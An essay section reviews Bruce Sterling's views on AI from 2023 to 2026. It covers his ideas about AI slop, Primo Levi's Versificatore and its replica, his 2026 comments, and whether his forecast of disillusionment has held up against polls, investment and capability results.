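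The claim about translation is wrong as a general rule. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated* (2024), Brian Thompson and colleagues matched 6.4 billion sentences from web pages in 90 languages. About 57% of the sentences appeared in three or more languages, and the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be. This pattern is consistent with publishers running poor English text through machine translation into dozens of languages, probably to sell advertising. Sterling hasn't encountered this problem because he chooses what he translates. But the finding supports his larger point, since the same software can help a reader in Turin or fill the web with junk, depending on who runs it and why.

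In October 2025 the search-marketing firm Graphite estimated how much online writing is AI-generated by running an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive. The share that the detector attributed to AI rose from very little before ChatGPT to about half in November 2024, then stopped rising. Graphite also found that people wrote about 86% of the articles appearing in Google's search results. The firm guessed that publishers had noticed how badly AI articles rank. If so, the share levelled off for a commercial reason while the models kept improving, as one would expect from Sterling's account. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated article need not be slop, so half is at best a rough upper limit on the share of slop.

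Still, "business practice" can't be the whole explanation, because companies had the same motive fifteen years earlier, when they paid people a few dollars per article to attract search traffic. A publisher gains from another page whenever the page earns more than it costs. Suppose a junk page brings in fifty cents over its lifetime. The publisher loses money if a writer charges five dollars for it, but makes almost a hundred times the cost in profit if a language model produces it for half a cent. Language models lowered the costs of a business that already existed. Andrew Alden, another participant in the conversation, came close to this point when he said that natural intelligence had already filled the world with trash and microplastic, so nobody should be surprised by what the artificial kind does to our shared mental space.

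The most famous slop was aimed at people rather than web crawlers. Sterling mentions "Shrimp Jesus", a series of generated pictures that merged Christ with shellfish and spread on Facebook in 2024. The page owners wanted people to look, click and type "Amen", because Facebook's ranking software then showed the pictures to more users.

Lebkowsky supplied another awkward case an hour and a half later by pasting in his AI assistant's response to Sterling. It called "AI slop" a "compelling encapsulation", restated Sterling's two posts in longer words and recommended "intentionality, design, and ethical creation". Nobody was selling anything, and the readers were human. Sterling himself later used the word more loosely. In August 2025 he asked Microsoft's chatbot to redraw an old cartoon of a cyberpunk with modern equipment and then to describe the result. He captioned the exchange "LLM slop".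 The description was a long inventory that included pockets that "likely contain EMP grenades". Sterling had asked for it and read it, so by his January account it was hardly the worst kind of slop, though, as with the junk pages, nobody meant any of it.

He thought harder about this in another 2025 essay, *The Story of Filboid Studge, or, Rebuilding Imaginary Futures*. In a 1911 story by the British satirist Saki, an artist makes a disgusting breakfast cereal popular with a poster of the damned in hell, who cannot get any. Sterling noticed that Saki's description of the poster reads like a prompt. His "Option Zero" was to leave it alone, because an "AI-Slop" stunt might insult the author and feed coal to "data centers owned by cruel billionaires". His next option was to hire an art historian, an artist and a printer, which no one would pay for. He generated the poster anyway, in several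 styles, though the chatbot balked at a version with rich people of 2025 in hell. He decided that one steampunk version would have struck Saki as "impressive and alarming". He ended by asking how anyone would know when they had done a good job with a thing like this.

### Levi's Versificatore

On 12 March 2025, at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in Austin, Sterling gave a speech called *How to Rebuild an Imaginary Future*. Its subject was *Il Versificatore* ("The Versifier"), a short comic play by Primo Levi, the Italian chemist and writer best known for his account of surviving Auschwitz. The play appeared in print in 1960, and Levi included it in his 1966 collection *Storie naturali*, published under the pseudonym Damiano Malabaila. According to *Introduzione. La fantascienza di Primo Levi* (Lima, Maiolani and Malvestio, 2023), the publisher wanted to keep Levi's science fiction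 apart from his serious work. The paper band around the book read "Fantascienza?" ("Science fiction?").

The play takes place in a poet's office. Pereira and de Paula (2022), in *Poesia, tecnologia e catástrofe*, list the day's orders: two poems for parties, a wedding poem for a countess, fourteen advertisements and a song for Milan's football victory on Sunday. The secretary says this is not much, but the poet is exhausted and sends for Mr Simpson, who sells office machines for the American company NATCA. Simpson demonstrates the Versifier. The secretary objects that a machine cannot have the poet's taste, but the poet thinks she is afraid of losing her job, and he buys it. In the epilogue he tells the audience that he has been very happy with the machine, that it has since learned to write prose, and that it wrote the play they have just seen.

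Mindplex's *Writing in the 1960s, Primo Levi anticipated today's LLMs* (2025) quotes the instruction manual as the poet reads it aloud. The user chooses a subject, a genre and a metrical form, and may also choose a period. To make rhymes, the machine searches its dictionary for rhyming words, gives priority to those that suit the meaning, and builds the lines around them. If none are suitable, it uses poetic licence to alter a word or invent one. A red knob inside the case controls how much licence it can take.

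In the best scene, this procedure runs into trouble as the machine composes a sonnet in lines of eleven syllables, the standard Italian metre. The English translation begins well enough, with dank old lanes and the smell of figs, and its first four lines end in "old", "air", "bold" and "spare". The strictest Italian sonnets have only two rhyme sounds in the first eight lines, so the poem needs more words that rhyme with "air". The machine gets stuck there. It announces "We seem to be blocked", and every line from then on ends in the same sound. It calls for Simpson, whose name comes out as "Sinsone", asks him to bring his tools and tells him which fuse to change. To keep the rhyme, "number" becomes "numbair" and the fuse's serial number, 8617, becomes one very long word ending in "are". The poet is delighted that the machine can diagnose its own fault and report it in verse.

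Sterling calls the play "a prophetic vision" of large language models. His simplest reason is that the Versifier "works with prompts, very much like ChatGPT". The better reason is that Levi understood how people would react. In the play, a salesman promises relief from drudgery, a secretary worries about taste and wages, and a tired professional signs the contract. The Italian book site Sololibri likens the secretary's complaints to many humanists' opinions about ChatGPT. *If this is an Author* (Miglianti, 2025) describes a seminar at Wesleyan University that read the play and then used ChatGPT to discuss what an author is.

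The play also fits Sterling's argument about slop more closely than he seems to have said. Pereira and de Paula point out that the machine is a symptom of mechanised writing, not its cause. The poet was already producing verse in bulk for anyone who would pay, and the machine made it cheaper to produce.

There are two reasons to be careful with the word "prophetic". First, Levi could draw on the computer poetry of his time. Pereira and de Paula mention the poet Nanni Balestrini, whose experiments in combining phrases by computer were known in Italy by 1962. Second, Lima and colleagues, who noticed the likeness to ChatGPT some weeks before Sterling wrote about it in la Repubblica in September 2023, treat it as a good joke. They note that Levi also imagined human hibernation, and that nobody calls him a prophet for that. Their essay opens with a paragraph ChatGPT wrote about Levi's stories,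 which is mostly correct but wrongly says that the Versifier turns people into poems.

### Where the likeness fails

Levi's rhyming procedure is one of the closer matches. Two weeks after the SXSW speech, Anthropic's researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined the activity inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it wrote couplets. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before it had written a word of the second line, they could detect "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates for the rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the model picks a rhyme first and builds the line towards it, much as the manual says. Nobody programmed that procedure; the model learned it from being trained to predict text. Sterling's "nothing more than" description in Eindhoven had excluded learned rules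 of this kind.

The Versifier is less like a language model in other ways. Its four dials let the user specify far less than a prompt in ordinary language. It stops and reports a fault, whereas language models are usually criticized for carrying on fluently when they have gone wrong. It has a dictionary but no collection of other people's poems, so there could be no dispute over training data. The poet also owns the machine and keeps it on his desk, while most ChatGPT users rent time on remote computers.

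Sterling built a comic routine on that last difference. In October 2025, at the Turin art fair Paratissima, he interviewed a prototype of the Versifier on stage. The machine boasted that it had no software and was older than transistors. It said the other AI poets were global networks in the clouds, while it was "a local machine that sits on one desk". It dismissed them as "stochastic parrots" that gush a billion words a day and lack any "vincolo di forma", or formal constraint. It planned to write in every historical language of Piedmont, the region around Turin, from Celtic to the Jewish dialect that Levi loved. The snobbery is part of the joke, but a formal constraint is also a serious answer to slop, because it makes each line take some effort.

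He has also written a sequel to the play, *Il Versificatore Sixty Years Later*. The poet's orders are now for clickbait, promotion of a new cryptocurrency and website copy for Piedmontese tourism. Simpson's grandson, a hacker, offers an AI assistant called Giovanni and promises that it is "Helpful, Honest and Harmless", a formula that Anthropic's researchers had popularised in 2021. The poet objects that Simpson, who trained Giovanni, is none of those things himself. Simpson explains that he means harmless "to me personally". The exchange applies Sterling's complaint about owners to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, by showing that a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else.

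### The replica

Part of Sterling's speech in Austin was about a project to build a working Versifier. The machine is being made by Share Festival, a technology art festival in Turin where he is art director. The first step was a polystyrene model, according to *The Versifier*, a Re-Creative podcast episode with Sterling. In the episode, he says the machine is probably "the most prophetic object" in Italian science fiction.

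The project grows out of design fiction, the practice of making objects from an imagined future so that people can handle them and argue about them. Sterling, quoted by Near Future Laboratory (2025), credits the designer Julian Bleecker with the term and recalls that before it nobody knew how to do this on purpose. The Versifier reverses the practice by making an object from a future imagined sixty years ago.

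Sterling gave his reasons on 7 December 2025 at MUFANT, Turin's museum of science fiction, at an event advertised in Turismo Torino's *La fantascienza di Primo Levi. Dal Versificatore a Chat GPT* (2025). He said that an ordinary museum restores damaged originals, but the Versifier never had an original. It was a voice, then a typescript, a record, a newspaper page and a chapter in a book, and for Italian television in 1971 it was a prop made of plywood and glass. He compared it to a magic lantern, the candle-lit ancestor of the slide projector, and said "You can't save the lantern itself", but you can plan to save the magic. He had reached the same conclusion in 2004, at the end of a long study of dead media, when he decided that media die because the equipment they depend on does.

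Sterling shared the stage with Google's translation service, which translated him into Italian and interrupted him. It introduced him as a cyberpunk writer who ought to be in a museum. Its closing lines expressed the worry that if typewriters and television sets had died, it might not last long either.

By then the replica had progressed beyond the October prototype, which Sterling described as "a large cardboard frame full of tubes". The American design company Multiplayer had since used scans from the 1971 broadcast to make an accurate three-dimensional computer model, from which the museum can produce more copies. Sterling said that the machine could talk, make music, translate and tell its own history, and he hoped to see it guiding visitors. He also said that it "needs a scriptwriter", which suggests that it performs lines written by people and does not yet compose sonnets of its own.

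## His view of language models in 2026 and the fate of his forecast

On 14 January 2026, five weeks after he spoke about the Versifier at the Turin museum, Sterling admitted that he had not seen language models coming. He was writing in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2026), a conversation on the WELL. He wrote that he had expected a world of fewer and fewer people and thought he had some idea what it would be like. He "didn't anticipate at all" the "tsunamis of people-like statistical-parrot entities" that could hear, talk, see, translate, make jokes and psychoanalyze, and maybe even walk around and grip things.

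"Parrot" comes from a 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru and their co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning. Sterling repeats the insult, but nearly all the rest of his sentence lists abilities. He is also a little hard on himself. In 2015 he predicted that future things would be much more like Siri, so he did foresee talking machines with charming manners, though not how much they would be able to do.

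Sterling connects language models with falling populations. A day earlier in his conversation with Lebkowsky, he had described an era of "radically shrinking populations and disturbed landscapes", with demolished villages and shuttered factories in Hungary, Russia and Ukraine. He doesn't find this altogether sad. He says Turin, where he has spent most of the century, is rather like that, and that he enjoyed the elbow-room. He sees language models as "people-putty", a filler for the gaps in a society that is breaking down and where "there's nobody born next door".

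Sterling seems to be describing what language models might be for. An old man in a half-empty town probably has more use for a talking machine than someone with six grandchildren next door, and there will be more such old men. Sterling offers no evidence that people use chatbots this way, though someone could check. His idea doesn't explain where language models came from. They grew out of research on machine translation and an enormous supply of text on the web, and one of ChatGPT's largest markets is India, whose population is still growing.

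He then partly takes this back, saying the trend is so strange that it feels more like "a collective hallucination". He had just read an article about Centralia, a Pennsylvania town that sits on a coal fire and that nearly everyone has left. It is mostly weeds turning into forest, rather than the permanent science fiction dystopia it should be. He writes that perhaps one year we will wake up and realize that "we've really been in Centralia all along". He may well be right if he means that people see persons where there are none. But if he means that the abilities might turn out to be imaginary, his own list is evidence against that, because it includes translation, and whether a translation is usable is a matter of fact.

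### Coders, designers and a good parody

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes, runs and repairs software from instructions in ordinary English. On 12 January Sterling reported that professionals whose judgement he respects were saying things like "we may be solving all of software" and "I have godlike powers now". Vibe-coding means asking for programs this way without reading much of the code. It reminded Sterling of the acid tests, the LSD parties the novelist Ken Kesey held in the 1960s. He wrote that he wouldn't believe the acid was godlike, but was "ready to believe that it's like acid".

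The joke doesn't address the professionals' claim. People on LSD often felt they had had a great idea but had no good way to test it the next morning, whereas a program can be tested by running it. Brian Slesinsky, a hobbyist programmer in the same conversation, gave a more useful report. He compared his coding agent to a ghost mechanic: it announces a fix, he tries it, the fix fails, he passes on the error message, and it tries something else. In that setting, a hallucination is another idea that didn't work. A few days later in Sterling and Lebkowsky's conversation, Slesinsky said he had begun asking the agent for feasibility studies of his half-baked ideas, and that it would tell him tactfully when one wasn't worth the effort. He said "the project learns even though ghosts don't", because each new session starts from scratch and reads the plans that earlier sessions left behind.

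By 16 January Sterling was taking the coders more seriously. Friends had told him that design schools were collapsing, and he argued that design would outlast them. He wrote that programmers who encounter Claude Code are declaring that they have to stop being "software-typists" and become organizers of context, branding visionaries and interface designers. Writing as a coder, he said that if a product takes ten days to ship, the hard part is getting people to like slop and "not panic at the very sight of it".

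This makes economic sense because, when code becomes cheap to write, knowing what to build and persuading people to use it account for more of the cost. Slesinsky's experience supports the first half of that argument. But he joked that he had been promoted to "pointy-haired boss", the clueless manager in the comic strip *Dilbert*, which is closer to management than to design. The design work also may not stay with people, and Sterling himself undercuts the idea two posts later, when he marvels at how well the models can "design".

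In the same post he says that language models are "utterly saturated" in science fiction and can produce "quite a good" parody of Bruce Sterling. This is a fair-sized compliment, because a parody has to identify and exaggerate what is distinctive about a writer. In 2023 a MetaFilter reader had suggested, as an insult, that someone had asked ChatGPT for an article in his style. Sterling still calls the parody slop. He had used the same word a week earlier in his conversation with Lebkowsky, when he decided to "slop one up" and generated a picture of a Chinese flying car to illustrate his argument. In January 2025 the word had meant junk that people make for money and are ashamed of. A year later he was using it for almost anything a model produces, including things he had asked for and liked.

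He was gloomier about the fiction people write. He said mass-market paperback novels had disappeared in the United States, and the American urge to speculate about science had "gone straight into market speculation". He called the result "megacorporate sci-fi as grift", in which companies promote the Mars colony rather than the satellites and the Metaverse rather than the surveillance, though he didn't include superintelligence, which would also fit.

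He was kinder to a similar Chinese document. The Tengchong forum, a gathering of scientists and business people in south-western China, had issued 91 pages of predictions for 2049, with artificial superintelligence first on its list of ten visions. Sterling thought it neither propaganda nor hype. "I think it's a manifesto", he wrote. When a participant called Hal said he had grown old and cynical waiting for such things, Sterling said he felt the same way, but wondered whether some of them might happen "in a Chinese way". Ruskin Teeter, another participant, found little new in the document and doubted the forum's account of who had attended. Sterling doesn't explain why he calls a grand vision a grift when American companies sell it but a manifesto when a Chinese forum issues it. People at Tengchong had money at stake too, since the forum boasted of more than 600 entrepreneurs and financiers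 in the announcement he quoted.

On 15 January, between these posts, Sterling put "Robot in Roses" on his Medium page and called it a cultural relic. He wrote that the story, which he attributes to "Bruno Argento", his Italian pen name, had been "quite avant-garde" nine years earlier, but he didn't say which technical developments had dated it. The main one is probably that machines can now make pictures in abundance. In the story, a robot artist called the Winkler has made only thirty-one catalogued works in eight years, and critics follow it on foot in the hope of another. By 2026 anyone could generate thirty-one pictures in a morning, and critics would not go looking for them. The scientist who wants the robot destroyed calls artificial intelligence "an old and malignant idea", but she is speaking in 2187 and the critic Wolfgang argues with her, so neither character's opinion can safely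 be taken as Sterling's.

### Whether Lent has come

He does not seem to have published anything further on AI between that January and December 2026. His last comments on disillusionment are therefore two posts from 17 January, which are about technology in general and don't mention AI. He wrote that the "bubbly sense-of-wonder" exists but has a short shelf-life, and that you shouldn't "bet-the-farm when you're drunk on it". He borrowed the phrase "trough of disillusionment" from the consultancy Gartner, whose curve shows expectations of a new technology soaring, crashing and partly recovering. Sterling didn't find the trough sad, and compared it to a vaccine.

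This repeats, in calmer language, the 2023 forecast of carnival followed by Lent, though only part of that forecast is certainly Sterling's. He wrote that Lent was "well on the way", but the phrase "mature regret" appeared in the standfirst, which an editor may have written. The idea that language models are a "false dawn" comes from the LessWrong review *Bruce Sterling on the AI mania of 2023*, whose writer introduced it with "I suspect".

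The craze has not ended. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put its weekly users at 1.2 billion, about twelve times ChatGPT's number in 2023. This is weaker evidence that the craze continues than it seems, because a mania can collapse while use keeps growing. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002 while people kept joining the internet.

Investment is a better measure, since it shows what people expect. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to its announcement, excerpted by the essayist Gwern (2026) in *February 2026 News*. The company put its revenue at $14 billion a year and said this had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Investors were paying about 27 times annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected much more growth. Axios (November 2026), in *U.S. economy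 grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, cited business investment in the AI build-out as one reason for an upward revision of US growth.

The Lent that Sterling forecast could still come through the credit markets. By the autumn, investors were worrying that AI's demand for capital was raising interest rates for other borrowers too. Cory Doctorow, another science fiction writer and critic of the technology industry, is also still waiting for the bubble to pop. Salon (2026) discussed his new book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, in June. A reverse centaur is a person who serves a machine instead of being assisted by it.

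Sterling gave no date, so nothing that has happened so far can refute him. But a forecast can lose value without being refuted. Suppose a reader in mid-2023 gave Lent a chance p of arriving in any one year. The chance of getting to December 2026 without it is then

(1 − p)^3.4

which is about 9% if p is one half and about 38% if p is one quarter. Someone who took "well on the way" to mean soon should by now think Sterling misread the calendar. Someone who only expected a crash eventually has learned much less, but then that person was never told much.

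Sterling's own posts also count against Lent. The programmers he described in January 2026, announcing their godlike powers, sound like people at a carnival.

### Fear without a hangover

At first, polls seem to favor the case for regret. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

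But people are disillusioned when something turns out to be less than they were promised. Those who say AI is moving too fast have nearly the opposite complaint, that there is too much of it or that it is too powerful. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which they would be unlikely to fear if they thought the technology was a failure.

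The current worry about AI isn't remorse after a carnival, either. The Pew Research Center found in August 2023, a few weeks after Sterling's essay, that 52% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI. Many of the people now worried never shared the excitement, so they can hardly regret it. Penance would also involve giving something up, but the number of users kept rising.

The polls fit Sterling's other image much better, the horseless carriage whose success people came to regret. The public is in roughly that position, using chatbots every week while telling pollsters it dislikes where AI is going. But these surveys cover only Americans, and their questions are about AI in general, so they can't separate regret over chatbots from fear of what may come next.

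### Whether language models were a false dawn

The LessWrong reviewer's guess put superhuman intelligence decades and unknown breakthroughs away, with another "AI winter" in the meantime, when interest and funding would collapse as they did in the 1970s and late 1980s. The guess is reasonable, since Sterling is on record as a sceptic about AGI, but he has never given a date and shouldn't be held responsible for the reviewer's.

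This forecast has done badly, whoever it belongs to. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release.

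A proof of this kind is unusually good evidence because it is either valid or not, regardless of whether the machine "really" understands primes. Mathematicians had looked for one for more than 150 years.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a broader range of skills than mathematics does. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Such a rise in eight months, on a new benchmark designed to expose what language models lacked, is hard to reconcile with the view that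 they are a dead end.

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A defender of the false dawn could argue that this may have been the missing breakthrough, and that the 2026 systems are no longer the language models of 2023. The argument has some merit, but the change took a year or two rather than decades, and developers added it to networks that had first learned to predict text. If it was the missing breakthrough, language models were a real beginning, and Sterling's forecast, as the reviewer presents it, was wrong about how long further progress would take.

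One part of the reviewer's sketch looks better now than it did then. He wrote that after the craze, people would still be living with the consequences of having created "glib, multitalented, relentless artificial persons". Sterling's "people-like" entities of 2026 closely resemble them, though the winter the reviewer predicted has not come first.

### Whether his reading needs weak machines

Some of Sterling's commentary depends on AI being less capable than its promoters claim. In Eindhoven he said he liked artificial intelligence better the stupider it was, and most of his jokes since then have needed it to be a bit stupid. "Parrot" and "collective hallucination" suggest that there is less behind the talk than people imagine, but "collective hallucination" does not describe a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His complaint about science fiction as grift also assumes that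 companies use it to make up for a lack of substance in the product. If the product does much of what its promoters said it would, their science fiction looks more like ordinary advertising, or even a warning. His 2013 argument, reported by Dvorsky, that a Singularity "has no business model" is out of date, because a company can now collect billions of dollars a year while it tries to build superintelligence.

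Sterling treats arguments about doom as performances and folk tales, which is a sensible way to study people who are excited about a toy. But if the machine can do what no mathematician could, finding out whether those people are right becomes much more urgent than studying what their stories express.

Yet Sterling's most carefully worked-out arguments get stronger as the machines improve. In his 2025 conversation with Lebkowsky, he said slop was "not inherent in AI" and cited a system good enough to win its makers a Nobel Prize. He has also asked what Siri's owner wants from it, a question that matters more when the assistant is competent. Lebkowsky made a similar point in January 2026, when he said people should worry less about AI than about what the powerful might do with it, for example that a government might use it to track and target its perceived enemies. That danger would be much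 smaller if the tracking worked badly. Even the claim about programmers becoming designers depends on the code being good.

Other writers have shown that a cultural account of AI need not be dismissive. The literary scholar Ted Underwood contrasts researchers who called the models "parrots" with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who call AI a "cultural technology", like libraries, the printing press and language. On this view, the models improved because they learned to imitate vast collections of human texts and images, so culture explains their strength. *AI as Social Technology* calls language models "a new force in the world" and argues that myths at least twenty years older than the technology obscure what it will do. Sterling's treatment of the Basilisk and the Shoggoth is similar, but the paper does not suggest, as he does, that the technology behind the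 myths is feeble.

Most of Sterling's cultural reading could still hold if AI became highly capable, but only if it also did what its owners wanted. He assumes this when he focuses on Apple rather than Siri, or on the people selling slop rather than the slop itself. He has departed from this assumption at length only once, in the passage of his 2023 essay about a Shoggoth that its own builders can't understand. If a capable system pursued something its owners had not intended, knowing who profits from it would no longer explain what it did.
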